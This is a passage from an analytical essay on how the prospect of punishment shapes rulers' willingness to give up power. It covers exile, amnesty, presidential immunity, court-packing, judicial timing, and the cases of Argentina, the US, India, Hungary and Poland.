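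Goemans also finds that defeat in war raises a leader's risk of irregular removal but has little effect on his risk of losing office by regular means. He summarises his earlier study of the First World War, which argued that German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they knew they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them afterwards. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, turn this into a formal model of bargaining between states. In the model, a leader concedes more to secure peace when the outcome has less effect on his hold on office and when losing office has milder consequences. They report that the model correctly predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get involved in wars. The same logic applies to a controller negotiating his departure, although they tested it on wars between states.

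### Exile since Pinochet's arrest

For much of the twentieth century a hated ruler could retire abroad. Idi Amin, whose regime killed several hundred thousand Ugandans, fled in 1979 and lived out his life in Saudi Arabia. In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, while he was visiting London. This was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. Governments also agreed that year to create the International Criminal Court.

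*Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) compares "culpable" leaders, who presided over mass atrocities, with other leaders. Before 1998 the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to do so.

In *The Price of Justice*, an early conference draft of the study (Krcmaric 2014), each observation is one leader in one year between 1960 and 2010. A leader counts as culpable from the year his state begins a campaign that kills at least 1,000 civilians. The analysis controls for the intensity of any civil war, revolutionary activity, democracy and how closely the leader's country votes with the West at the United Nations. It finds no detectable link between culpability and exile for 1960 to 1997. For 1998 to 2010, it finds that culpable leaders had about one-eighth the odds of going into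 exile that other leaders had. The standard error is large, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from about a third to nearly 100 per cent.

Another weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that other things changed around the same time. Krcmaric treats Pinochet's arrest as a shock that other rulers could not have foreseen and then learned from once it happened. But a ruler in 2005 also had fewer Cold War patrons willing to take him in, which may partly explain the drop in exile.

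The cases make his explanation plausible. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, gave up power in 2003 in exchange for asylum in Nigeria. Western governments then pressed Nigeria to hand him over, and George W. Bush refused to meet its president until it did. Nigeria did so in 2006, and a UN-backed court sentenced Taylor to fifty years in prison. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi turned down offers of refuge from several states and fought until rebels killed him. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who had not used overwhelming force against protesters, fled that same year.

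The deterrent side of the theory also has some support. *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric 2015) finds that since 1998 civil conflicts have lasted longer under culpable leaders, but also that leaders have been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities than before. A ruler who wants to keep exile available has a reason not to begin mass killing, while one who has already begun has a reason to fight on. As with the fall in exile, the fivefold fall calls for caution, because many things besides fear of prosecution could have reduced mass killing after the Cold War.

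### Where the findings conflict

Escribà-Folch and Wright (2015), in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*, ask whether prosecutions in one country discourage dictators in neighbouring countries from giving up power. They began with data that Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink had used to defend human rights trials, as they explain in *Another Follow-Up to Sikkink* (Escribà-Folch and Wright 2011). They find an effect only in personalist dictatorships, where power depends on one man and not on a party or an army command. These regimes are less likely to democratise when their neighbours prosecute. The proposed reason is that a ruling party or an officer corps can expect to keep some influence after a transition and so protect its members, while a personal ruler's circle loses everything with him.

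Kim and Sikkink found that countries in transition which prosecuted human rights abuses became less repressive than those that did not. Krcmaric points out that their sample contains only countries already moving to democracy or peace, so it cannot show how trials affect rulers who never leave. Both findings can be true, and a government deciding whether to prosecute its former dictator would then be weighing the benefit at home against possible harm in a neighboring dictatorship.

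Findings about timing are harder to reconcile. Prorok, a political scientist who studied a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, finds that culpable leaders, rebels as well as rulers, were less likely to end a war or make concessions. More than half of that period came before Pinochet's arrest, when Krcmaric finds no relationship between culpability and the length of conflicts. Prorok and Krcmaric may be measuring different kinds of guilt. Prorok also finds that culpable leaders were more likely to be punished after doing badly in a war, and domestic enemies could punish them long before any international court could. If domestic punishment explains Prorok's result, international justice strengthened an incentive that already existed.

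Michael Gilligan's formal model of the International Criminal Court, which Krcmaric discusses, predicts that the court will not prolong any dictator's rule, because in the model states refuse asylum only to a ruler desperate enough to surrender to the court anyway. Krcmaric objects that this result depends on states being able to shelter a wanted man without consequences for themselves, and Nigeria's experience with Taylor shows that they often cannot.

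Some rulers may deliberately increase the punishment they would face if they lost power. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010) report that autocrats who join human rights treaties stay in office longer than those who don't. Hollyer's explanation, in the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011), is that a ruler who accepts prosecution if he falls convinces his opponents that he will fight to stay, so they make less effort to remove him. Another possible explanation is that secure autocrats sign because they don't expect to fall.

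### Amnesty, exile and lighter penalties

An amnesty reduces q to zero, so the ruler loses only his office by leaving. But if he expected one from the start, it would also remove the deterrent to the first abuse. Society would do best to threaten punishment and then forgive. However, this works only if the ruler does not expect forgiveness, and each amnesty gives the next ruler reason to expect it.

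A controller offered amnesty for giving up power also has to believe the promise. Pinochet left the Chilean presidency in 1990 with a 1978 amnesty decree protecting his officials, remained commander of the army for eight more years and then became a senator for life. None of this protected him from arrest in London, because a foreign court does not have to honour another country's bargain. Kim (2024) argues that international justice has made amnesty harder to offer in civil wars. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) describes the evidence about trials, amnesties and similar measures as mixed.

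Exile weakens deterrence less than a full amnesty does, since the ruler loses his country and often much of his property. It also moves him beyond the reach of successors who could break a promise to leave him alone at home. After the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos out of the Philippines in 1986, Congressman Stephen Solarz, one of his fiercest critics, said asylum was worth accepting to avoid bloodshed. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2022), in *I'll Be Back*, quote him and ask whether exiled leaders go on to destabilise the countries they left. Since 1998, exile has become conditional in practice, because rulers accused of mass atrocities can no longer trust their hosts to protect them. This preserves much of the deterrent, but it leaves the rulers it fails to deter with no safe place to go.

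A state can also limit the penalty to the loss of office. In the United States, impeachment can only remove an official and bar him from future office, and any further punishment needs a separate criminal trial. Without such a trial, a president at the end of his last term would have nothing to fear from leaving, but the threat of losing office would hardly deter him during that term, which is the problem Barro raised. Barro's conditional pension would restore a modest penalty, and in the example above a penalty under 50 would still let him leave.

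All these remedies make it more attractive to leave. A state can instead make it harder to stay, without weakening deterrence. If a ruler's chance of falling is 70 per cent, no penalty in the table gives him a reason to hold on, so courts can be as severe as they like. That chance depends on simultaneous checks. South Korea could threaten Yoon with life imprisonment without giving him a reason to hold on, because its checks had left him no realistic way of staying.

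### Immunity for official acts

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a former president has absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for acts within his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the charge would not intrude on the executive's authority and functions. Courts may not look into the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. The case arose from federal charges against Donald Trump over his attempt to overturn his defeat in the 2020 election. The Court held that he was absolutely immune for his discussions with Justice Department officials, including those about investigating alleged election fraud.

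The majority mainly argued that a president who feared prison would hesitate over decisions the country needs him to make. It also warned that each administration might start prosecuting the one before. If every president expects his successor to prosecute him, losing an election becomes dangerous, and even a fairly honest president has a reason to cheat to stay in power. Immunity for official acts removes that danger and still leaves private crimes, such as taking bribes for personal favours, open to prosecution in principle. Prosecutors may also abuse their power, and q is high even for an innocent man if his enemies control the courts. On this view, routine transfers of power are worth a small loss of deterrence.

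Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered the navy's special forces to assassinate a rival, or organised a military coup to keep power, would now be immune. Even if later courts read the ruling more narrowly than she did, a controller does his worst damage through official acts. He removes reviewers by dismissing prosecutors, commanding troops and declaring emergencies, which a private citizen cannot do. Immunity for such acts lowers the penalty for trying to stay in power as well as for earlier abuses.

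Immunity is also most credible where it is least needed. A president can rely on it where presidents leave on schedule and courts respect precedent, but he would very probably have left anyway. A ruler who controls the army and whose successors would rewrite the law has no reason to trust it, and so has a strong reason to keep power. Holding office protects him better than immunity does. Prosecutors dropped the federal election case against Trump after he won the 2024 election, because the Justice Department does not prosecute a sitting president.

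The case for immunity is strongest for ordinary disputed decisions, such as a drone strike or a failed border policy, where the threat of prosecution does little good and could make elections more dangerous to lose. It does not extend to acts meant to cancel an election, disable a court or prolong a term. Punishing only such attempts to keep power makes them riskier without making it riskier to leave office. South Korea's constitution similarly shields a sitting president from criminal charges except for insurrection and treason.

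## Courts that rule late: who sits on them, when they dare, what they can repair

A law that punishes attempts to keep power works only if judges later apply it. By then the controller may have chosen the judges. If he has not, they may still wait until he is weak before ruling against him, and by that time they may be able to repair little of the damage.

### How long it takes to fill a court

Suppose a court has N judges who serve terms of T years, and their seats fall vacant at even intervals. N/T seats then fall vacant each year, so a controller who fills every vacancy will have chosen half the court after T/2 years, whatever its size.

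An actor who has concentrated control needs eight judges for a majority on a court of 15, so winning one takes slightly longer than half a term. The eighth vacancy comes after at most 4.8 years with nine-year terms, as on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, and after at most 6.4 years with twelve-year terms, as on Hungary's Constitutional Court.

| Court of 15 judges | 9-year terms | 12-year terms |
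|---|---|---|
| Time between vacancies | 7.2 months | 9.6 months |
| Majority, if the controller fills every vacancy | 4.8 years | 6.4 years |
| Seats he has filled after four years | 6 or 7 | 5 |
| Seats he has filled after eight years | 13 or 14 | 10 |
| Majority, if he fills two vacancies in three | 7.2 years | 9.6 years |
| Majority, if he fills one vacancy in three | never | never |

A government with a single four-year term just misses a majority under the nine-year design, so one or two early resignations would give it control of the court. Under the twelve-year design it is three judges short. Longer terms therefore protect a court better against a leader who must win re-election, but they also keep his judges in place for longer after he has gone. The longest-serving judges, whom he did not appoint, leave first. His successor also has to wait for eight vacancies, so recovering the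 court takes as long as capturing it did.

A controller can get a majority sooner by adding seats. Argentina's Supreme Court had five judges when Carlos Menem became president in 1989, and a new law raised the number to nine. The four new seats would have left him one short of a majority, but two of the old judges resigned, so he appointed six of the nine (Helmke 2002, *The Logic of Strategic Defection*). On a court of 15, a controller who had already appointed five judges would need six new seats for a majority of 11 out of 21.

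Dividing the power to appoint judges protects a court better than long terms do. If the president, the parliament and the judges each choose a third of the court, a controller who holds only the presidency can fill at most five of 15 seats. This works only while the other two stay independent of him. Requiring the opposition's consent to each judge has a similar effect, but the two sides may fail to agree and leave seats empty. The South Korean court that removed Yoon had eight judges and was about to lose two more.

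The arithmetic works only if judges side with the man who appointed them. Many do not, and some Argentine judges have imprisoned the politicians who chose them.

### Why politicians create courts they do not control

Since an independent court limits whoever is in power, it is not obvious why politicians ever create one. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, explains it as insurance. The people who write a constitution do not know whether they will win the first election held under it. A court that can strike down laws will obstruct them if they win and protect them if they lose. They create one when

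p · C > A

Here p is their chance of losing, C is the average harm that losing would do them, and A is the harm they expect from judges ruling against their wishes. With made-up values of 50 for C and 15 for A, they want a court when their chance of losing is above 30 per cent.

In an older account, William Landes and Richard Posner argue that independent judges make laws last, which makes those laws more valuable to the interest groups that lobby for them. One objection is that judges cannot stop a later legislature from repealing a law. Ginsburg thinks this matters less for a constitutional court, because a constitution is harder to change than a statute.

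He also contrasts insurance with the idea that politicians create courts to make their promises believable. If courts are meant to reassure small parties, they should be strongest where one party dominates, because small parties have the most to fear there. The insurance theory predicts that courts will be weakest there, because the dominant party expects to keep governing and doesn't want to be constrained.

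Ginsburg tested this with Eastern European data on 18 countries, comparing the design of each constitutional court with the size of the largest party in the legislature. Countries with more divided politics tended to have stronger and more independent courts. The sample is small, and countries hoping to join the European Union had another reason to build strong courts. *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, which covers 204 countries from 1781 to 2011, also attributes adoption to domestic electoral politics. It finds no general evidence that countries were copying an international norm.

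Ginsburg's remark that autocrats have no need for judicial review is harder to defend. *Models of Constitutional Review*, by Ginsburg and Versteeg, reports that nearly three-quarters of the world's constitutions provide for it, including those of many non-democracies. His own inequality suggests one reason autocrats might want it. Loyal judges make A small, so a ruler who has them gains from a powerful court even if he is unlikely to lose power, because the court will protect him from his successor if he does. Such a court may be completely independent of the next government without being at all independent of him.

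Politicians also lose interest in insurance once the danger has passed. *Bargaining Constitutional Design in Italy* (2010) presents the Italian constitutional court as insurance of this kind. The Christian Democrats supported it while negotiating the constitution after the Second World War, then delayed it once they held power. The constitution took effect in 1948, but the court did not sit until 1956.

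### Judges who turn against a falling government

Judges may rule against a controller who could dismiss them if they expect somebody else to hold that power soon. Helmke developed this idea from Argentina, where Supreme Court judges have life tenure on paper but served an average of 5.6 years in the decades after Juan Perón's rule, compared with 16.3 years for American justices. The armed forces replaced the whole court after their coup in 1976, and Raúl Alfonsín's elected government replaced it again in 1983.

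A judge in that position has more to fear from the next government than from the one that appointed him. While the present government looks secure, he does best to support it. Once it looks likely to lose power to its opponents, he does best to rule against it, preferably in the cases those opponents care about most. Helmke calls this strategic defection.

She collected 7,562 votes by individual judges between 1976 and 1995, from 932 cases in which the state was a party or the dispute concerned a decree of the sitting government. She then compared each government's last months with the years before, allowing for differences between judges. Her main models use 3,968 of the votes.

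Under Argentina's military regime, judges voted against the government 36 per cent of the time up to 1980, 48 per cent in 1982 and 46 per cent in 1983, when the regime ended. Under Alfonsín the figure rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent in his last two years. In the models, the increase over the final two years is 20 percentage points for the military and about 9 for Alfonsín. Menem's judges became 11 points more likely to support him in the last year of his first term, when he was heading for re-election in 1995.

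The change was greatest in the cases with the most at stake. The likelihood of a vote against the military government rose by 56 percentage points in cases about its own decrees. The change was most abrupt in habeas corpus cases, in which a court can order a detainee's release. None of the 11 votes in 1981 went against the government, while 69 per cent of the 39 votes in 1982 did. Lawyers had been bringing such cases since 1976, so new abuses do not explain the difference. New judges do not explain it either, because the four judges who sat both before and during the last two years of military rule became 41 percentage points more likely to vote against its decrees.

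The pattern has an exception in 1986, when judges opposed Alfonsín in 58 per cent of their votes on decrees although, by Helmke's dating, he was not yet weak. Helmke also counts each vote separately, but judges deciding the same case hear the same arguments and often agree, so the data contain less information than the number of votes implies. Still, the pattern appears under both a dictatorship and an elected government, and it is absent under the president who was not about to lose. *Judicial independence in unstable environments, Argentina 1935-1998* (2002) supports it over a longer period, finding that judges were less likely to vote against the government when the president had firmer control of the legislature.

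The Argentine judges became willing to rule against the military government after other people had taken the risks of opposing it. By 1981 the government faced mass protests, a failing economy and a palace coup among its own generals. Most of the people it abducted had disappeared in its first three years, and a habeas corpus ruling in 1982 could not help anyone whom soldiers had killed in 1977. In the deterrence condition, *a* is the chance that the reviewer decides against the controller, and it stays low for as long as the controller looks secure.

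### The US Supreme Court in wartime

American justices have much less to fear from the next government, yet many lawyers believe that they defer to the government during a war and defend rights again afterwards. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) tested this in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, using all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases the Court decided between its 1941 and 2001 terms. The Court decided 23 per cent of them while the country was fighting the Second World War or a war in Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf or Afghanistan.

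Simply comparing wartime and peacetime cases would mislead, because wartime courts happened to be more liberal and mostly sat earlier in the period. The researchers therefore paired each wartime case with a similar peacetime one, looking for the same political balance on the Court, the same kind of lower-court ruling, a similar date and similar press attention. Any remaining difference within the pairs should be due to the war.

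In cases unrelated to the war, a person claiming a violation of rights was about 10 percentage points less likely to win in wartime. The estimates ranged from 7 to 16 points depending on how strictly the researchers matched the cases. On average, claimants won about half the time. The drop was largest, at 13 points, in cases about free speech and other First Amendment rights, and due process cases showed no drop. The Court's decisions recovered in peacetime. Levey (2013) found a similar shift after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms.

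Cases that a war itself produced, such as disputes over the draft, deportation and wartime protest, matter more for the question of delay. Some reached the Court during the war and others after it. If judges only needed the danger to pass, the later claimants should have done better, but Epstein and colleagues found no detectable difference. They argue that they would have found a large effect if one existed. That is too confident, because they had only 134 such cases, or 62 after matching, and the margin of error on their last matched estimate runs from a drop of about 25 points to a rise of about 23. An effect as large as the one in ordinary cases could easily have gone undetected.

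Their explanation is that in war cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress authorised what the president did. They admit that they built this theory from the same data, so those data can't test it independently. If it is right, a controller who also dominates the legislature has little to fear from this kind of review, because he can get the authorisation he needs.

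### What Milligan got back

Even a court willing to rule usually reviews a law only after it has taken effect. By then, as Ward and Gabel point out, it can no longer prevent the damage. How much it can repair depends on the kind of damage, and the best-known American example is one of the more favourable cases.

In October 1864, soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the Civil War. A military commission convicted him of conspiring against the Union and sentenced him to hang, although the civilian courts in Indiana were open. President Andrew Johnson changed the sentence to life imprisonment in May 1865, after the main Confederate armies had surrendered. In April 1866 the Supreme Court ordered Milligan's release, and published its reasons that December. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no right to try him. Five of them added that even Congress could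 not have given it that right while the civilian courts were open.

The Court had avoided the question during the war. In February 1864 it declined to review the military trial of Clement Vallandigham, another opponent of the war, saying it had no jurisdiction over military commissions. Justice David Davis acknowledged in the Milligan opinion that wartime feeling had prevented calm discussion of the issue.

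Milligan regained his freedom 18 months after his arrest, which was possible only because Johnson had not hanged him. He then sued the officers responsible, and in 1871 a jury awarded him five dollars, after a time limit on such claims had reduced what he could recover.

### Korematsu, 1942 to 2018

In February 1942, ten weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from parts of the country. The army used this power to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the west coast and hold them in camps. Around two-thirds were American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, refused to leave home. Police arrested him that May, and a federal court convicted him.

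The Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction in December 1944 by six votes to three. On the same day, in Ex parte Endo, it ruled that the government could not keep detaining a citizen whose loyalty it conceded. The two decisions fit the theory of Epstein and colleagues fairly well, because Congress had made it a crime to disobey the exclusion orders but had never clearly authorised long detention of loyal citizens. The army had announced the end of mass exclusion the day before the rulings.

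In the early 1980s a legal historian, Peter Irons, and a researcher, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, found documents that the government had kept from the Court. They showed that the government's own intelligence agencies had contradicted the army's claims of spying and signalling to enemy ships, and that the War Department had altered the army's official report before the justices could see it. Korematsu used these papers to reopen his case, and in November 1983 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, vacated his conviction. As with Yoon's drone flights, the decisive evidence came out only afterwards. The precedent stood, however, because a trial judge cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

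Congress provided the money through the Civil Liberties Act of August 1988, which apologised and gave 20,000 dollars to each former detainee who was alive when it became law. About 82,000 people received it, from 1990 onwards. Roughly a third of the detainees got nothing, mostly because they had died. For someone held for three years, the payment came to under 7,000 dollars a year. A 1948 law had paid about 37 million dollars for lost property, on claims of 148 million. Neither law returned the farms and shops that families had sold within days of the removal orders.

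The Supreme Court disavowed its *Korematsu* decision in *Trump v. Hawaii* in June 2018, 13 years after Fred Korematsu died. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the decision was "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

| What the state did | Later decision | Delay | What people got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests Milligan, October 1864 | Supreme Court orders his release, April 1866 | 18 months | His liberty |
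| Arrests Korematsu, May 1942 | Judge vacates his conviction, November 1983 | 41 years | A clean record |
| Same | Congress apologises and authorises payments, August 1988 | 46 years | 20,000 dollars for each survivor |
| Same | Supreme Court disavows its 1944 decision, June 2018 | 76 years | Nothing further |

### India's Emergency

In June 1975 a court in Allahabad found that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had broken election law in her 1971 campaign. It cancelled her seat in parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. On 25 June, while her appeal was pending, the president proclaimed a state of emergency at her request, citing "internal disturbance". The cabinet learned of it the next morning. The police arrested opposition leaders overnight, and the government censored the press. Over the next 21 months the government detained about 110,000 people, most of them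 without trial.

Gandhi had already influenced the Supreme Court without filling a majority of its seats. By convention, the most senior judge becomes chief justice. In April 1973, just after the Court had limited parliament's power to amend the constitution, her government passed over three more senior judges who had ruled against it and promoted A. N. Ray, who had ruled for it. All three resigned. The remaining judges had learned that ruling against the government could keep them from becoming chief justice.

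Two days after the proclamation, the president suspended the right to go to court to enforce the constitutional guarantee of life and personal liberty. Nine of the regional high courts held that detainees could still argue that their detention broke the detention law itself. The government appealed, and on 28 April 1976, in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that detainees could not. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that, on his argument, a court could do nothing even if a policeman killed a man out of personal spite. Justice H. R. Khanna, who was next in line to be chief justice, dissented. In January 1977 the government promoted a judge from the majority over him, and he resigned. All four judges of the majority served as chief justice at some point.

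Voters restrained Gandhi after the Court had refused to. She called an election in January 1977, and historians still disagree about why, although many think she expected to win. That March her Congress party lost power for the first time since independence, and she lost her own seat. The Emergency ended that month, 11 months after the Court had refused a hearing to detainees, some of whom were still in custody.

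The new Janata Party government appointed a commission of inquiry under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice. Gandhi refused to testify on oath. In three reports published in 1978, the commission found that nothing in the country's condition had justified the Emergency and that she had acted without consulting her cabinet. It also documented arbitrary arrests, the demolition of poor neighbourhoods and a coercive mass sterilisation drive. The commission could establish facts but not punish anyone. The police arrested Gandhi in October 1977, and a magistrate released her the next day for lack of evidence. Parliament expelled her and jailed her for a week in December 1978. In 1979 it passed a law creating special courts to try crimes of the Emergency, but the governing coalition fell apart that summer.

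Gandhi won the January 1980 election with about two-thirds of the seats. The prosecutions collapsed, and copies of the Shah reports became so hard to find that her opponents accused her of suppressing them. Her successors had held power for 34 months. No one chiefly responsible for the Emergency went to prison for it under a conviction that lasted.

Changes to the constitution lasted longer. The 44th Amendment, which took effect in 1979, replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for emergency. It required the cabinet to give its advice in writing and both houses of parliament to approve by special majorities within a month, with a fresh vote every six months. It also barred any government from suspending access to the courts over life and personal liberty, which reversed the effect of *ADM Jabalpur*. The Janata government passed the amendment with votes from Congress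 members because it lacked a two-thirds majority in the upper house.

The Supreme Court formally overruled *ADM Jabalpur* in August 2017, 41 years after the decision, in a case about the right to privacy. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, whose father had been one of the four judges in the 1976 majority, wrote the leading opinion. By then Indira Gandhi had been dead for almost 33 years, and the amendment had long since closed the gap the ruling had opened.

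### Whether a late ruling binds the next controller

Lawyers often argue that rulings like these, though too late for the victims, will restrain the next ruler. The argument has some merit. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in Korematsu, compared a bad precedent to a loaded weapon, ready for any official who could claim an urgent need. Once the precedent is overruled, officials can no longer rely on it. A clear ruling can also make it easier for police officers and soldiers to refuse unlawful orders together.

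Milligan's later history is discouraging. Less than three months after the Court published its reasons, Congress authorised military commissions across most of the defeated South. When a Mississippi editor, William McCardle, challenged his detention there, Congress removed the Court's jurisdiction over his appeal, and in 1869 the justices accepted this and dismissed the case. In July 1942 the Court allowed a military commission to try eight German saboteurs, at least one of whom claimed American citizenship. The army executed six of them in August, before the justices published their reasons in October. Roosevelt's attorney general then advised him, in words Epstein and colleagues quote, that the Milligan case was practically "out of the way". During the same war, military courts in Hawaii tried civilians for nearly three years. The Supreme Court ruled against those trials in 1946, after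 the war.

The government of the day lost nothing when the justices disavowed *Korematsu*. In the same judgment they upheld, by five votes to four, President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority was repeating the mistake it condemned, by accepting a national security claim without looking hard at the evidence. The majority replied that the two policies had nothing in common. Courts tend to correct decisions like *Korematsu* when nobody powerful still needs them. In 2018 no government was holding people under *Korematsu*, and in 2017 no Indian government was relying on *ADM Jabalpur*.

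Under the deterrence condition, a good precedent helps least when a controller can remove independent reviewers, which is also when it matters most. Suppose a late ruling raises the chance that future judges decide against a controller from 0.5 to 0.8, with the other chances at 0.8, a four-year delay and the same discounting as before. If the worst penalty is 100, the prospect of review deterred him from acts worth less than 17 to him before the ruling, and deters him from acts worth less than 27 after it. But if his act also cuts independent reviewers' chance of survival to 0.1, the ruling raises the limit only from about 2 to about 3.4. The gain is small because a precedent binds only judges who want to follow it and doesn't stop the controller from replacing them.

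India offers some evidence that courts can rule against a leader who has returned to power. In 1980, with Gandhi back in office, the Supreme Court struck down an Emergency-era amendment that had barred judicial review of constitutional changes. The chief justice was Y. V. Chandrachud, one of the four judges who had ruled against the detainees in 1976. The 1980 ruling does not fit the Argentine pattern, since Gandhi was at the height of her second period of power.

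The 44th Amendment probably restrained Indira Gandhi more than any judgment did, although its effect is hard to separate from her memory of losing in 1977. She did not proclaim another national emergency before her assassination in 1984, despite serious violence in Punjab and Assam, but her government brought back preventive detention in 1980. Her son Rajiv succeeded her and won an even larger majority. In 1988 his party amended the constitution again, restoring "internal disturbance" as a ground for emergency in Punjab alone and allowing the government to suspend the protection of life and liberty there. He never used the power, and a new parliament repealed it after he lost the 1989 election.

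## What a successor legislature can undo: Hungary and Poland compared

India's parliament did more than its courts to undo the Emergency, but only because the Janata government found enough votes to amend the constitution. Hungary and Poland show how much this matters, because Hungary's new parliament had enough votes to amend the constitution and Poland's did not. In both countries a governing party gained control over courts and public offices, then lost an election. Each party had entrenched its decisions by leaving behind rules and officials that made them hard to reverse. Fidesz, the party of Viktor Orbán, governed Hungary from 2010 until a new party, Tisza, defeated it in April 2026. Law and Justice, the party of Jarosław Kaczyński, governed Poland from 2015 until December 2023, when a coalition under Donald Tusk replaced it.

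Fidesz governed Hungary for twice as long as PiS governed Poland and entrenched itself more deeply, yet Tisza amended the constitution to remove Fidesz's president within ten weeks of taking office. In Poland, Tusk's coalition has governed for almost three years and still has not enacted its main laws on the courts.

### How Fidesz entrenched itself

In 2010 Fidesz won about 53 per cent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, which was enough to replace the constitution. It adopted a new one, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011 without opposition support. Many subjects, including elections, the courts, the media regulator and the basic rules on pensions, now required a "cardinal law", which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. A party that beat Fidesz with an ordinary majority could form a government but could not change much of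 what governments usually change. In 2011 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticised the range of subjects that required cardinal laws.

Fidesz then filled the offices that could obstruct a successor. It raised the number of constitutional judges from 11 to 15, lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve and dropped the rule that gave the opposition a say in nominating them. By 2013 it had chosen most of the court. The chief prosecutor and the head of the supreme court received nine-year terms, longer than two parliamentary terms. A Budget Council of three officials had to approve the annual budget while public debt exceeded half of national income, and the president could dissolve a parliament that had passed no budget by 31 March. In principle, a hostile council and president could therefore have forced a new government into another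 election within a year.

Fidesz cut short the terms of some people who had held these offices since before 2010. András Baka, president of the supreme court, had criticised the government's judicial reforms. The new constitution ended his mandate three and a half years early. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had violated his rights, but he did not get the post back. Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for all judges to 62, which forced out senior ones. The EU's Court of Justice found this unlawful in 2012 (Human Rights Watch, *Hungary*, 2026). The next year Fidesz lifted the age limit for constitutional judges so that five it favoured could stay.

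Hungary's 2011 electoral law protected Fidesz only as long as it was the largest party, because the law gives the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes. In 2014 Fidesz won 133 of 199 seats, exactly the number needed to amend the constitution, with about 45 per cent of the party-list vote.

### How Law and Justice entrenched itself

Law and Justice never had a two-thirds majority in the Sejm, Poland's lower house. In October 2015 it won 235 of the 460 seats, and its ally Andrzej Duda had become president that August. It could pass ordinary laws but not change the constitution, so it relied on appointments and on refusing to obey rulings it disliked.

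The fight over Poland's 15-member Constitutional Tribunal began with Civic Platform, Tusk's party. It expected defeat in 2015, so it changed the law to let the outgoing Sejm elect judges in advance, as European Pravda's *Спільна справа влади та опозиції* (2026) recounts. This was insurance of the kind Ginsburg describes. A few weeks before the party lost, the old Sejm filled five seats, three of which fell vacant before the new Sejm met and two afterwards. Duda refused to swear in any of the five judges. The new Sejm then elected five of its own, and he swore them in.

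The Tribunal, where longer-serving judges still had a majority, ruled that the outgoing Sejm had been entitled to fill three of the seats but not the other two. The government rejected the ruling. Poles call the judges who took the three seats that were already filled *dublerzy*, or understudies. By the end of 2016 Law and Justice had installed one of its nominees, Julia Przyłębska, as the Tribunal's president. In 2020 the Tribunal banned abortion almost completely, and in 2021 it ruled that EU law does not take priority over the Polish constitution. Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to the party, succeeded Przyłębska in 2024, a year after Law and Justice left government.

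The change to the ordinary courts affected many more people. The National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges, and judges chose most of its members until a 2017 law gave that choice to the Sejm. According to Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026), about 3,000 judges owe their posts to the reconstituted council. Poland's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the council was not independent, and the European Court of Human Rights reached the same conclusion in 2021. But the judges kept hearing cases, and each divorce or bankruptcy they decided gave someone a reason to want their appointments left in place. The main obstacle for a successor in Poland was the number of people who had come to depend on what Law and Justice had done, whereas in Hungary it was the two-thirds rule.

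### Hungary in 2026

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats (ntv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026), eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. It benefited from the electoral law that Fidesz had written for its own advantage. Parliament elected Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, as prime minister on 9 May.

The new government first acted on bodies it could reach directly. It suspended the news service of public radio and television and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents regarded as a tool for intimidating critics, according to *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). One of its first constitutional amendments limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted terms back to May 1990. Magyar Nemzet, a daily that supports Fidesz, points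 out that Orbán was the only living politician this excluded.

The president was a harder case. Parliament elects him for five years, and in 2024 the Fidesz majority chose Tamás Sulyok, previously head of the Constitutional Court. The role is mostly ceremonial, but the president signs laws and can send them to the Constitutional Court before signing them. Magyar had campaigned on removing Sulyok and repeatedly called on him to resign. Sulyok refused, and on 29 May he asked the Venice Commission whether parliament could lawfully dismiss a head of state for political reasons.

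The government published the 17th amendment to the Fundamental Law on 22 June and gave the public five days to respond. Its main provisions were these:

- Sulyok's mandate would end the day after the amendment took effect. Parliament would elect a successor for at most five years, or until a new constitution.
- Constitutional judges would retire at 70, and any older judge would leave within about a month. This ended the term of the court's president, Péter Polt, who had been chief prosecutor for most of Orbán's time in power.
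- Nobody could sit in parliament for more than 12 years, starting with the next general election.
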